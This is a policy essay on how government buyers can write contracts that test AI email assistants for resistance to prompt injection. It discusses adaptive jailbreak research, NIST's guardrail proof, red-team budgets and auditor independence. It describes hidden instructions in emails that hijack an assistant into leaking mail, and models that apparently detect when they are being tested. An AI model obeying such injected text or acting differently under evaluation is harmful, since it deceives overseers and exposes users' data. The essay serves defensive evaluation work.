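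Federal agencies don't check much either. In the purchasing chapter, *Findings*, of GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 48% of agencies say they almost always put accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% almost always verify what vendors deliver, and about a quarter rarely or never do. The report gives agencies an average score of only 1.96 out of 5 for how well their technology meets the standards. Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have noticeably more accessible technology, but the comparison is rough because agencies rated themselves and the technology includes web content, much of which they presumably produce without a vendor.

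*VA Needs to Prioritize Accessibility for Individuals with Disabilities* (2025), an audit by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, examined 30 of the department's technology systems and found that four complied with Section 508. Officials had relied on standard contract language and vendors' own declarations, and many didn't know they were supposed to get the purchases reviewed. The auditors took the compliance ratings from the department's defect-tracking tool, so the sample may overrepresent troubled systems.

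Tillipman cites accessibility as a case where federal rules improved vendors' ordinary products. The Windows 95 episode supports this, but the later evidence is much weaker. If the email assistant's vendor had to fill in a similar form on prompt injection, its answers would probably be no more accurate than vendors' answers about accessibility, because prompt injection is harder to test. A free tool can easily find a missing image label, but measuring how often hidden instructions succeed takes a red team.

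### Secure development forms and software ingredient lists

The attestation policy that OMB cancelled in January 2026 relied on another kind of self-report. It grew out of President Biden's 2021 Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that vendors attested to their development practices on a common form written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

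A bill of materials is easier for a buyer to check than the form. An agency can compare the bill of materials with the software itself and see whether something is missing, but to verify the form it would have to watch the vendor's engineers at work. If a widely used library turns out to have a serious flaw, the agency can also use the list to find out whether it is affected.

A bill of materials would help less with the newsletter attack. It might show which open-source library the email assistant uses to read attachments, and perhaps which model it runs on, but not how the model handles a hidden instruction. An up-to-date list could at least reveal that the vendor had replaced the model. OMB now advises agencies that want a bill of materials for a cloud service to ask for one that covers the running system, which could reveal such a change.

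Little evidence shows how vendors responded. OMB's memo cancelling the mandate doesn't report how many vendors had signed, how accurate their statements were, or whether any had changed how they write software. Even if vendors' practices improved after 2021, the reason could be their private customers or their own experience of attacks.

The policy also had little time to work. The standard government-wide process began only in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, and many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A vendor that expected the requirement to be relaxed had good reason to sign the form and put off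 expensive changes.

Morrison Foerster expects the end of the mandate to create more uncertainty for vendors, because each agency can now ask for something different. An agency with good staff might replace the form with a real test, but others may well ask for nothing.

### The Pentagon stops short of outside checks

The Pentagon had much better evidence that self-reports don't work. The 2022 survey that Schoemaker cites had shown that far more defence suppliers claimed to follow Pentagon cybersecurity rules than did. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many of the companies that handle sensitive information.

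Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have expanded those outside checks, was due to begin on November 10, 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). In July the Pentagon suspended it and set up a task force to review the programme. Contractors had complained for years that the programme was too expensive for small and medium-sized companies. In the meantime, the Pentagon will rely on self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by its own staff.

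The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the decision in September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Over half supported the pause and some kind of reform, which isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. The assessors also had money at stake, but they asked a good question about how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that the department still has to answer it.

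Davies's stronger argument against CMMC was that it checks a company at only one point in time, and that "compliance doesn't equal security". She wants something closer to continuous checking, and noted that CMMC doesn't cover the machines on a manufacturer's production line. For now, the Pentagon will reduce outside checks of contractors, even though these criticisms are reasons to check them more often.

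It is unclear whether CMMC improved contractors' security before the suspension, because the 2022 survey was too early to show whether they prepared as the deadline approached. Suppliers that paid for an early assessment have lost part of their advantage, since they must now compete with others that waited. They may be slower to spend money on the next requirement. This matters for AI because section 1513 of the defense act requires the Pentagon to put its AI security framework into contracts through CMMC.

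### France's preference for open-source software

The best statistical evidence comes from a French policy that had little to do with security and aimed mainly to save money. In September 2012 the prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, issued a circular telling government departments to consider open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and change, whenever they bought new technology or made major changes to old systems.

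In the working paper *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) examined how the French circular affected contributions on GitHub, the main website where programmers share open-source code. Nagle used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in France with the change in 20 other European countries. If monthly contributions had risen by 80,000 in France and by 30,000 in the other countries, Nagle would attribute the 50,000 difference to the circular.

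France made at least an estimated 49,659 more contributions a month than it would have without the circular, or nearly 600,000 a year. An estimated 67 to 245 more people a month contributed for the first time. Contributions rose both during and outside working hours, so the increase probably did not come only from paid employees. Nagle estimates that companies would have had to spend about $20 million a year to produce the same code.

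Nagle also looked for effects on French companies. The number using open-source software rose by an estimated 0.6% to 5.4% a year, and the number of new IT startups by 9% to 18%. IT employment rose by 6.6% to 14% a year, while software patents fell by 5% to 16%.

Italy passed a very similar law one month before the French circular, but officials largely ignored it. More than three years later, the agency that had pushed for the law still wasn't following it. Nagle ran the same analysis with Italy in place of France and found no detectable effect on contributions. If a general trend had led both governments to favour open source and also led programmers to contribute more, contributions should have risen in Italy too.

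The result is still less certain than it looks, because Nagle counts contributions in absolute terms and GitHub was growing quickly. If contributions had tripled everywhere, a heavy contributor like France would have gained far more than a small country, with or without a circular. The Italian check wouldn't reveal this if Italy started from a lower level. For a fairer comparison, Nagle built a "synthetic France" from a weighted mix of other countries. Before the circular, it averaged 20,659 contributions a month, almost the same as the real France's 20,656. Afterward, the real France had more contributions in most months. This makes GitHub's growth a less likely explanation, but only one country had the circular, so anything else that happened in France in those years could have contributed.

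The estimates for startups and jobs are the least certain because they depend on a longer chain of causes. Another French policy that encouraged startups at the time could have produced a similar result.

For buyers of AI, the contrast between France and Italy is more useful than the exact estimates. The two governments adopted nearly the same text, but it seems to have had an effect only where officials followed it. Nagle didn't study whether the software became safer. Compliance with the circular was also much easier to check than resistance to attack, since a buyer can tell whether a program is open source by reading its licence.

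### What the more successful cases have in common

| Requirement | Could the buyer check the result? | Did the buyer insist? | Who could benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Windows settings | Yes, on each computer | Yes, it kept other configurations off the network | Mainly the Air Force |
| Access to Windows 95 | Yes, by trying a screen reader | Yes, Massachusetts threatened to cancel a contract and Missouri withheld one | All Windows users |
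| Section 508 reports | Yes, but many agencies don't | Inconsistently | All customers, if the vendor improves its standard product |
| Secure development forms | Hardly, without inspecting the vendor's work | Only until OMB ended the mandate | All customers, if the vendor improves its practices |
| CMMC | Yes, but it covers the contractor's network and not its products | It suspended the second phase | Mainly the Pentagon |
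| French open-source preference | Yes, from the licence | Apparently, unlike in Italy | Anyone who uses the software |

Vendors seem to have responded most when the buyer could check a property of the product and was prepared to go without the product. Massachusetts could find out whether Windows was usable for a blind employee by having one try it with a screen reader, without understanding how Windows worked inside. Its officials also kept checking after Microsoft had made its promise. Most agencies that collect accessibility reports could do the same, but they accept the product before anyone tries it.

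Other customers benefit only if the vendor sells everyone the same version. Microsoft built the screen-reader hooks for all Windows users, but it could satisfy the Air Force with settings that applied only to the Air Force's computers. The email assistant's vendor could likewise retrain the model that all its customers use or restrict only one agency's accounts.

Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and they are not a random sample. People wrote about the Air Force project largely because they thought it was a success. In both cases where a buyer got a large vendor to do something specific, the vendor was Microsoft, which had a single flagship product and a strong wish to keep government customers.

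Most of these requirements were also easier to meet than resistance to attack would be. When Microsoft made Windows work better with screen readers, it didn't face an opponent looking for new ways to make it fail, and an open-source licence stays open source. Only the Air Force set its requirement by having skilled people try to break in, but this produced a fixed list of settings that an administrator could check, and no such list exists for defending AI against hidden instructions.

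## Whether a contract can specify resistance to attack

A contract can require an email assistant to ignore hidden instructions, but no acceptance test can show that it will ignore all of them. The purchasing agency's red team tries some attacks, and the vendor passes if none of them works. A real attacker who hides instructions in a newsletter can keep rewriting it and needs only one version to work. Sceptics conclude that passing the test shows that the assistant resists the attacks the red team tried, but gives little evidence that it will resist the next one.

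Research on defences for language models mostly supports the sceptics' premise. It is strong evidence against a clause that demands a secure assistant, and almost as strong against one that demands a good score on a published test. But a contract can ask for less than complete security, by setting a minimum for the effort an attack must take or a limit on the damage a successful one can do.

### Published defences against adaptive attacks

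*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a stored set of old attacks or an automated attack not adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned its attacks to each defence and ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Its attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

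Stored attacks got past two defences that changed how the model's instructions were presented as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for stored attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. The team also tested four filters that try to detect attacks, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

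The low figures for the first three defences came from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and banking tasks. CAISI, the NIST office that assesses AI models, has also used it for testing. An agency could reasonably have written "no more than 2% on AgentDojo" into its contract and would then have accepted a product that a determined attacker could beat almost every time.

Automated attacks also missed some weaknesses. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people took part, so this doesn't mean that one hired tester would outperform the automated search.

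The 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks on the email assistant would succeed. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, so they didn't tightly limit computing power. Their automated attacker could also see the filters' confidence scores, whereas a stranger who emails a newsletter to an agency may not even learn whether the assistant read it. They also tested mostly research defences, one at a time, although they report that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem.

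### What NIST's proof establishes

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, adapted the proof from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of rules cannot prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The first version of the argument assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. It runs roughly as follows:

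1. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Take the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer can print this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that case, and print the prompt.
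4. For a large *n*, this search program is itself much shorter than *n* bits. It would have printed a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement, even though it is true.

A second version covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but Vassilev points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test them all.

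The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a newsletter without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocks every message is also finite, and it lets no attack through. To reach NIST's conclusion from the theorem, one must also assume that a useful assistant has to let ordinary messages in and that language offers endless ways to disguise an attack as one of them. Vassilev argues for the second assumption at length, and it is very plausible, but the experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

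Even in its strongest form, the result doesn't establish how rare successful prompts are or how much effort it takes to find one, and it gives attackers no method for doing so. Vassilev notes that each update to the guardrails can make old attacks fail. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. A contract can require all of these measures, but the proof rules out a warranty that the assistant will resist every possible attack, which a careful vendor should refuse to sign anyway.

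### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the agency's red team makes 300 attempts on the assistant and none succeeds. If the true attack success rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts.

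A system with a 1% attack success rate is still vulnerable to repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can send 300 emails in an afternoon, which raises the chance to about 95%.

Neither calculation holds for an adaptive attacker. The 1% bound assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who studies the defence will draw on different attacks, which is how a measured 2% turned into 96%. Making 30,000 attempts with the same set of attacks would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not account for new ones.

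The 63% figure assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may have a better chance. Once a wording works, the attacker can send it to every employee, and it will probably work on many of them. But some targets resist almost everything, so repeated attempts on them achieve little.

Assuming that attack attempts are independent can greatly overstate the risk from repeated attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, presumably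 because some test cases were far harder than others.

The results were slightly different in the public contest run by the same company, where Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. As a group, the participants neither ran out of working attacks nor became much more efficient. This can't show how a single attacker would fare against a single assistant, because participants moved freely between models and scenarios.

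A contract that limits the attack success rate needs to specify the number of attempts and the type of attacker. Opus 4.5 would have met a requirement of "below 5%" after one attempt but not after ten.

### Newer models are harder to attack

Vendors have made a lot of progress since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples, the upper bound on the true success rate would be about 2.3%, so "solved" slightly overstates the result even before attackers adapt to the new defences.

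Resistance to jailbreaks has improved too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests when the company tested jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its red team takes to find "universal" jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on a range of requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still found a way past every system it tested.

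In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, attributes the gains to engineering work rather than to greater intelligence in the models. Across models, scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Robustness seems to depend on how much effort the developer puts in, which a customer can influence. If it simply came with better models, buyers could wait for it and a purchase requirement would add little.

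### Fixed scores and adaptive tests

A fixed benchmark score is the easiest term to write into a contract. The test is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and the two sides will rarely disagree about the result. It can reveal a product with hardly any protection, as CAISI showed when it compared Chinese and American models in 2025.

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked login details. When testers used a common jailbreak technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

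The evaluation had a political purpose. It responded to the president's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary announced it as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results may not describe DeepSeek's online service. Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by small choices in the test design. An agency choosing between two email assistants would want to know which of the models it was getting, but it couldn't tell from the comparison whether the better one was good enough.

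Fixed tests stop being informative once products do well on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of another Chinese model in a simulated workspace with email, calendar entries and documents, much like the assistant's. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks and used whichever worked best. None hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated red-teaming system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. No model could do better than zero hijackings on the fixed attacks, so only the adaptive test could show that some were more resistant than GLM-5.2. The adaptive test covered one attack goal and one way of delivering the attack, with five runs for each model, so the ranking is tentative.

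There is also some reason to think such rankings will hold for attacks not yet invented. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post about the Gray Swan contest, reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If robustness only meant that a model had seen the right attacks in training, the transfer would probably be more even.

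An adaptive test needs a stated budget, such as a number of attempts, hours of work or an amount of computing power, because otherwise the result depends on when the testers stop. The contract should also specify how the attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had few failures in OpenAI's tests when users typed the injection themselves and more when it came through tools and outside content. The newsletter attack arrives the second way, so a vendor could mislead the agency by truthfully quoting the first result.

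A contract also needs to define "adaptive". Anthropic has tested its browser agent against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. This is a much better test than replaying a fixed list of attacks, but it might miss an approach that a person would invent for that particular agent.

### Hours to break and days to repair

The lock standards that Anderson and Fuloria criticised required a lock to resist picking for a set time. An agency could similarly require that skilled testers need at least 20 hours to find a reliable way to extract mail from the assistant. This would roughly measure how much an attack costs, which is what the agency wants to know. If a suitable expert charges $300 an hour, 20 hours cost $6,000. That might deter someone sending fraudulent emails at random, but not a company that wants to read its rivals' bids.

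The hours needed for a successful attack depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took five hours for help with biological weapons but ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on the dangers they fear most, which may not include a model forwarding an agency's mail. The contract therefore has to name the attacker's goal, and its figure can't be taken from a vendor's report on a different goal.

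The time needed to jailbreak a system depends on the tester, and it can fall suddenly. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A task that takes an expert 20 hours may take a newcomer with the right program much less time.

Since somebody will eventually find a working attack, the time it takes to fix the weakness may matter as much as the time it takes to find it. The record on fixes is mixed. During 2025 UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product, and their teams met about once a week. In spring 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding the jailbreak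 took six hours of expert work. OpenAI responded with a fix, but *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying it.

*Security Stress Test*, a 2026 evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek's previous model still worked unchanged on its V4 Pro model. An agency could have caught this in a few minutes by running one saved prompt on the new model.

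A deadline for repairs is easy to enforce if the contract says what counts as a repair. Otherwise, the vendor could block only the exact newsletter that carried the successful attack and declare the problem fixed within an hour. The testers should therefore reword the attack and try again.

### Limits on what a hijacked assistant can do

All of these measures are meant to predict how the model will react to hostile text. An agency can avoid much of the need for such predictions by requiring the kind of "stable core" that Patel discusses for certification, in which ordinary software holds outgoing mail until an employee approves it.

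Such a limit is much easier to test. The testers can replace the model with a small program that requests every forbidden action in turn, and check that the software blocks each one. They don't need to guess a future attacker's wording, because they already assume that the attack on the model succeeded. NIST's proof is also less of a problem here. Vassilev counts approval steps among the guardrails, but software that checks the address on an outgoing message doesn't have to decide whether the newsletter was malicious.

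Some vendors already work this way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft method that uses information-flow control to track where data came from and restrict its use accordingly. Microsoft combines FIDES with other layers, including one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated more than 95% of the time. A weak layer can still stop careless attackers, but an agency should give much more weight to FIDES, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

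Hard limits on the assistant's actions leave employees with some of the work they bought it to do. The limits also can't stop a hidden instruction from distorting a summary, so an agency needs to test the summaries against attacks as well as limit the actions.

### A sample requirement

The agency could combine these measures in a requirement like the one below. Its numbers are illustrative because no study has established the right thresholds for an email assistant.

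1. The testers attack the complete assistant as agency staff will use it, with the same model version, filters, permissions and connected files. The vendor supplies a record of this configuration.
2. An attack succeeds if text that the assistant reads causes it to send data outside the agency, delete or hide mail, or omit or misstate an important message in a summary. Warning the user afterwards does not cancel the success.
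3. Out of 1,000 stored attacks that the vendor has not seen, no more than five succeed.
4. For each of five attack goals, testers who know how the defences work spend up to 20 hours searching for an attack, by hand and with automated tools. The assistant fails if they find a text that works in at least 10 of 20 fresh mailboxes.
5. The testers replace the model with a program that requests forbidden actions. The surrounding software blocks every request that an employee has not approved.
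6. The assistant completes at least 97% of 500 ordinary tasks correctly and asks each employee for approval no more than five times a day on average.
7. Before any change to the model, filters or permissions, the vendor repeats items 3, 5 and 6 and retries every attack that has worked before. A new model also requires item 4, which the testers repeat at least every six months in any case. An urgent security fix may go live first if these tests follow within ten days.
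8. Within 24 hours of a report of a working attack, the vendor blocks the attack or switches off the affected function. Within 14 days it delivers a repair that also stops reworded versions.

Item 3 is a cheap first check. Five successes in 1,000 independent attempts give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, the same as none in 300, but the larger sample makes a decent product less likely to fail through bad luck. Item 4 doesn't use a percentage of attempts because skilled testers may make 200 poor attempts before they find a text that works everywhere, and a success rate of 0.5% would misrepresent that result.

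The parties to a contract should agree on what counts as a successful attack before they sign, because vendors and attackers disagree about it. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A program can check whether mail left the agency, but a person or an AI model has to judge the summaries. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges are unreliable and that attackers can fool them too, so people should review a sample of the verdicts.

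Retesting after updates is worthwhile because a newer model can be worse in some respects. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Anthropic also says that scores for earlier models have shifted because it updates its tests, so an agency that wants to compare this year's assistant with last year's should run both versions through the same test. OpenAI did something like item 7 when it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks.

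Item 4 is the expensive part. Five goals at 20 hours each take 100 hours, or $30,000 at $300 an hour. A vendor that changed its model every month would incur $360,000 a year in testing costs, almost as much as a $400,000 order for the assistant. The requirement would make sense for a product that many agencies use and can test together. A single small agency would probably be better off keeping the hard limits in item 5 and accepting a less extensive search.

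### How a vendor could game it

A vendor could meet this requirement and still deliver less protection than the agency expects, most simply by preparing for the stored attacks. Developers already buy attack data to train their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists synthetic jailbreaks and prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan among its training data. Training on such data is a good way to harden a model. But if the agency's testers got their 1,000 attacks from the same supplier, the vendor could do well on item 3 because its model had been trained on very similar ones, even if the agency had kept the exact wording secret.

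It could also make the assistant overly cautious. An assistant that refuses to act on any email containing a request would resist most hidden instructions but be nearly useless. Honest developers face this trade-off too. During one stage of Beam's safety training, its refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, although later training recovered most of the loss. Item 6 is meant to catch excessive refusals, but it will do so only if the 500 ordinary tasks include emails that legitimately ask the employee to forward or delete something. Without them, the vendor could block all such requests and still score 97%.

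The testers may not get the product that employees get. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. A red team that sends hundreds of attacks is likely to be flagged, so a vendor with a similar system might show the testers its strictest behaviour without intending to cheat. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The agency can reduce both problems by testing through ordinary staff accounts, without notice, and by mixing the attacks with realistic mail.

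The agency and the vendor could easily disagree over what counts as a new model under item 7. A vendor could retrain its model a little every week, call each version a minor update, and avoid the 100-hour search until the six months are up. By then the assistant might have little in common with the one that passed. The agency could require the full search whenever the total change since the last one exceeds some limit, but the only good way to measure how much a model's resistance has changed is to attack it. An easier safeguard is to run the stored attacks every week and repeat the full search if the results get noticeably worse. A vendor that had trained on those attacks would pass this check too, so the testers would have to keep writing new ones.

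## Who runs the test and what follows a failure

A well-drafted attack test still needs testers who want to find weaknesses and consequences for a vendor that ignores those weaknesses. The vendor can choose and pay the assessor, the buyer can run the test itself, or a public body can test products for many buyers at once. The best evidence on this choice comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported far more honestly once factories no longer picked them.

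### Assessors chosen and paid by the vendor

Anderson's warning that vendors will look for the most lenient assessor applies to red teams too. A firm that finds serious problems in almost every product will lose business until it becomes less strict, even if nobody takes a bribe. Vendors also hire Common Criteria laboratories and FedRAMP assessors.

The Indian state of Gujarat used the same arrangement to control industrial pollution. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000,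 so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. A control group of 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

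The colleges also checked some control plants without warning the auditors. In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

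Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the treatment group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This is better evidence than anything in the history of Common Criteria or FedRAMP, because the researchers assigned the reform at random and measured its effect on emissions as well as on paperwork.

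The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped. They also think the parts depend on each other. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and without repeat visits a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. An agency that assigned red teams at random but changed nothing else might get a much smaller effect.

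A red team is also harder to check than a pollution auditor. Two competent auditors who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent red teams could spend 20 hours on the same assistant and find different attacks, or one could find none. A missed attack therefore doesn't prove that a team was lazy or dishonest. An agency could have a second team retest a random sample of products, using the same versions and the same number of hours, but it would have to judge each testing firm on many tests.

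A different check might work better for AI. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly makes a random change and sees whether the monitor reports it. An agency could ask the vendor for a copy of the email assistant with one filter switched off and give it to the red team without telling the team about the change. If the team reports nothing unusual, it probably didn't test the assistant thoroughly.

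### Adverse selection in website seals

A lenient assessor can also attract a disproportionate share of vendors with bad products. This is adverse selection, as when drivers who expect to have accidents buy the most insurance. Suppose 80 of 100 AI vendors have good products and 20 have bad ones. If a quarter of the good vendors and half of the bad ones get a certificate, 20 good products and 10 bad ones are certified. A third of certified products are then bad, compared with a fifth of all products, so a buyer would do better to choose at random from all 100 than from the certified ones.

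Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) looked for this pattern in the TRUSTe seals that Anderson and Fuloria also discuss. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs gave each website a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, those with the seal were more than twice as likely as the rest to be untrustworthy.

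TRUSTe had little reason to be strict because, as Edelman (2006) points out, certifiers received a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. That could be true even if Edelman is right, because a seal can slightly improve each site that gets it and still attract worse sites than average. Better reasons for caution about the study are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal.

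Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had some positive value even though sites paid for that one too. Its requirements were somewhat stricter, so how hard the test is may matter as much as who pays for it.

Buyers should also watch whether a certificate gets easier to obtain. Edelman suggests that a certifier can build a reputation by certifying trustworthy members early on, then sell seals to less trustworthy ones while the public is slow to notice. JPMorgan's support for AIUC-1 is a good sign for its early certificates, but a buyer in 2030 would need newer evidence.

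### The auditors under the White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors for their most advanced AI when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

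In early December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

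Because the companies hire the auditors, they will presumably choose and pay them, as the control plants in Gujarat did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could even review controls it helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that developers can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

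*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The low price of audits in Gujarat suggests that such undercutting is a realistic fear. But AI developers have more to lose than a small textile plant if the public learns that an audit was a sham, and a truly independent board committee might insist on a good one.

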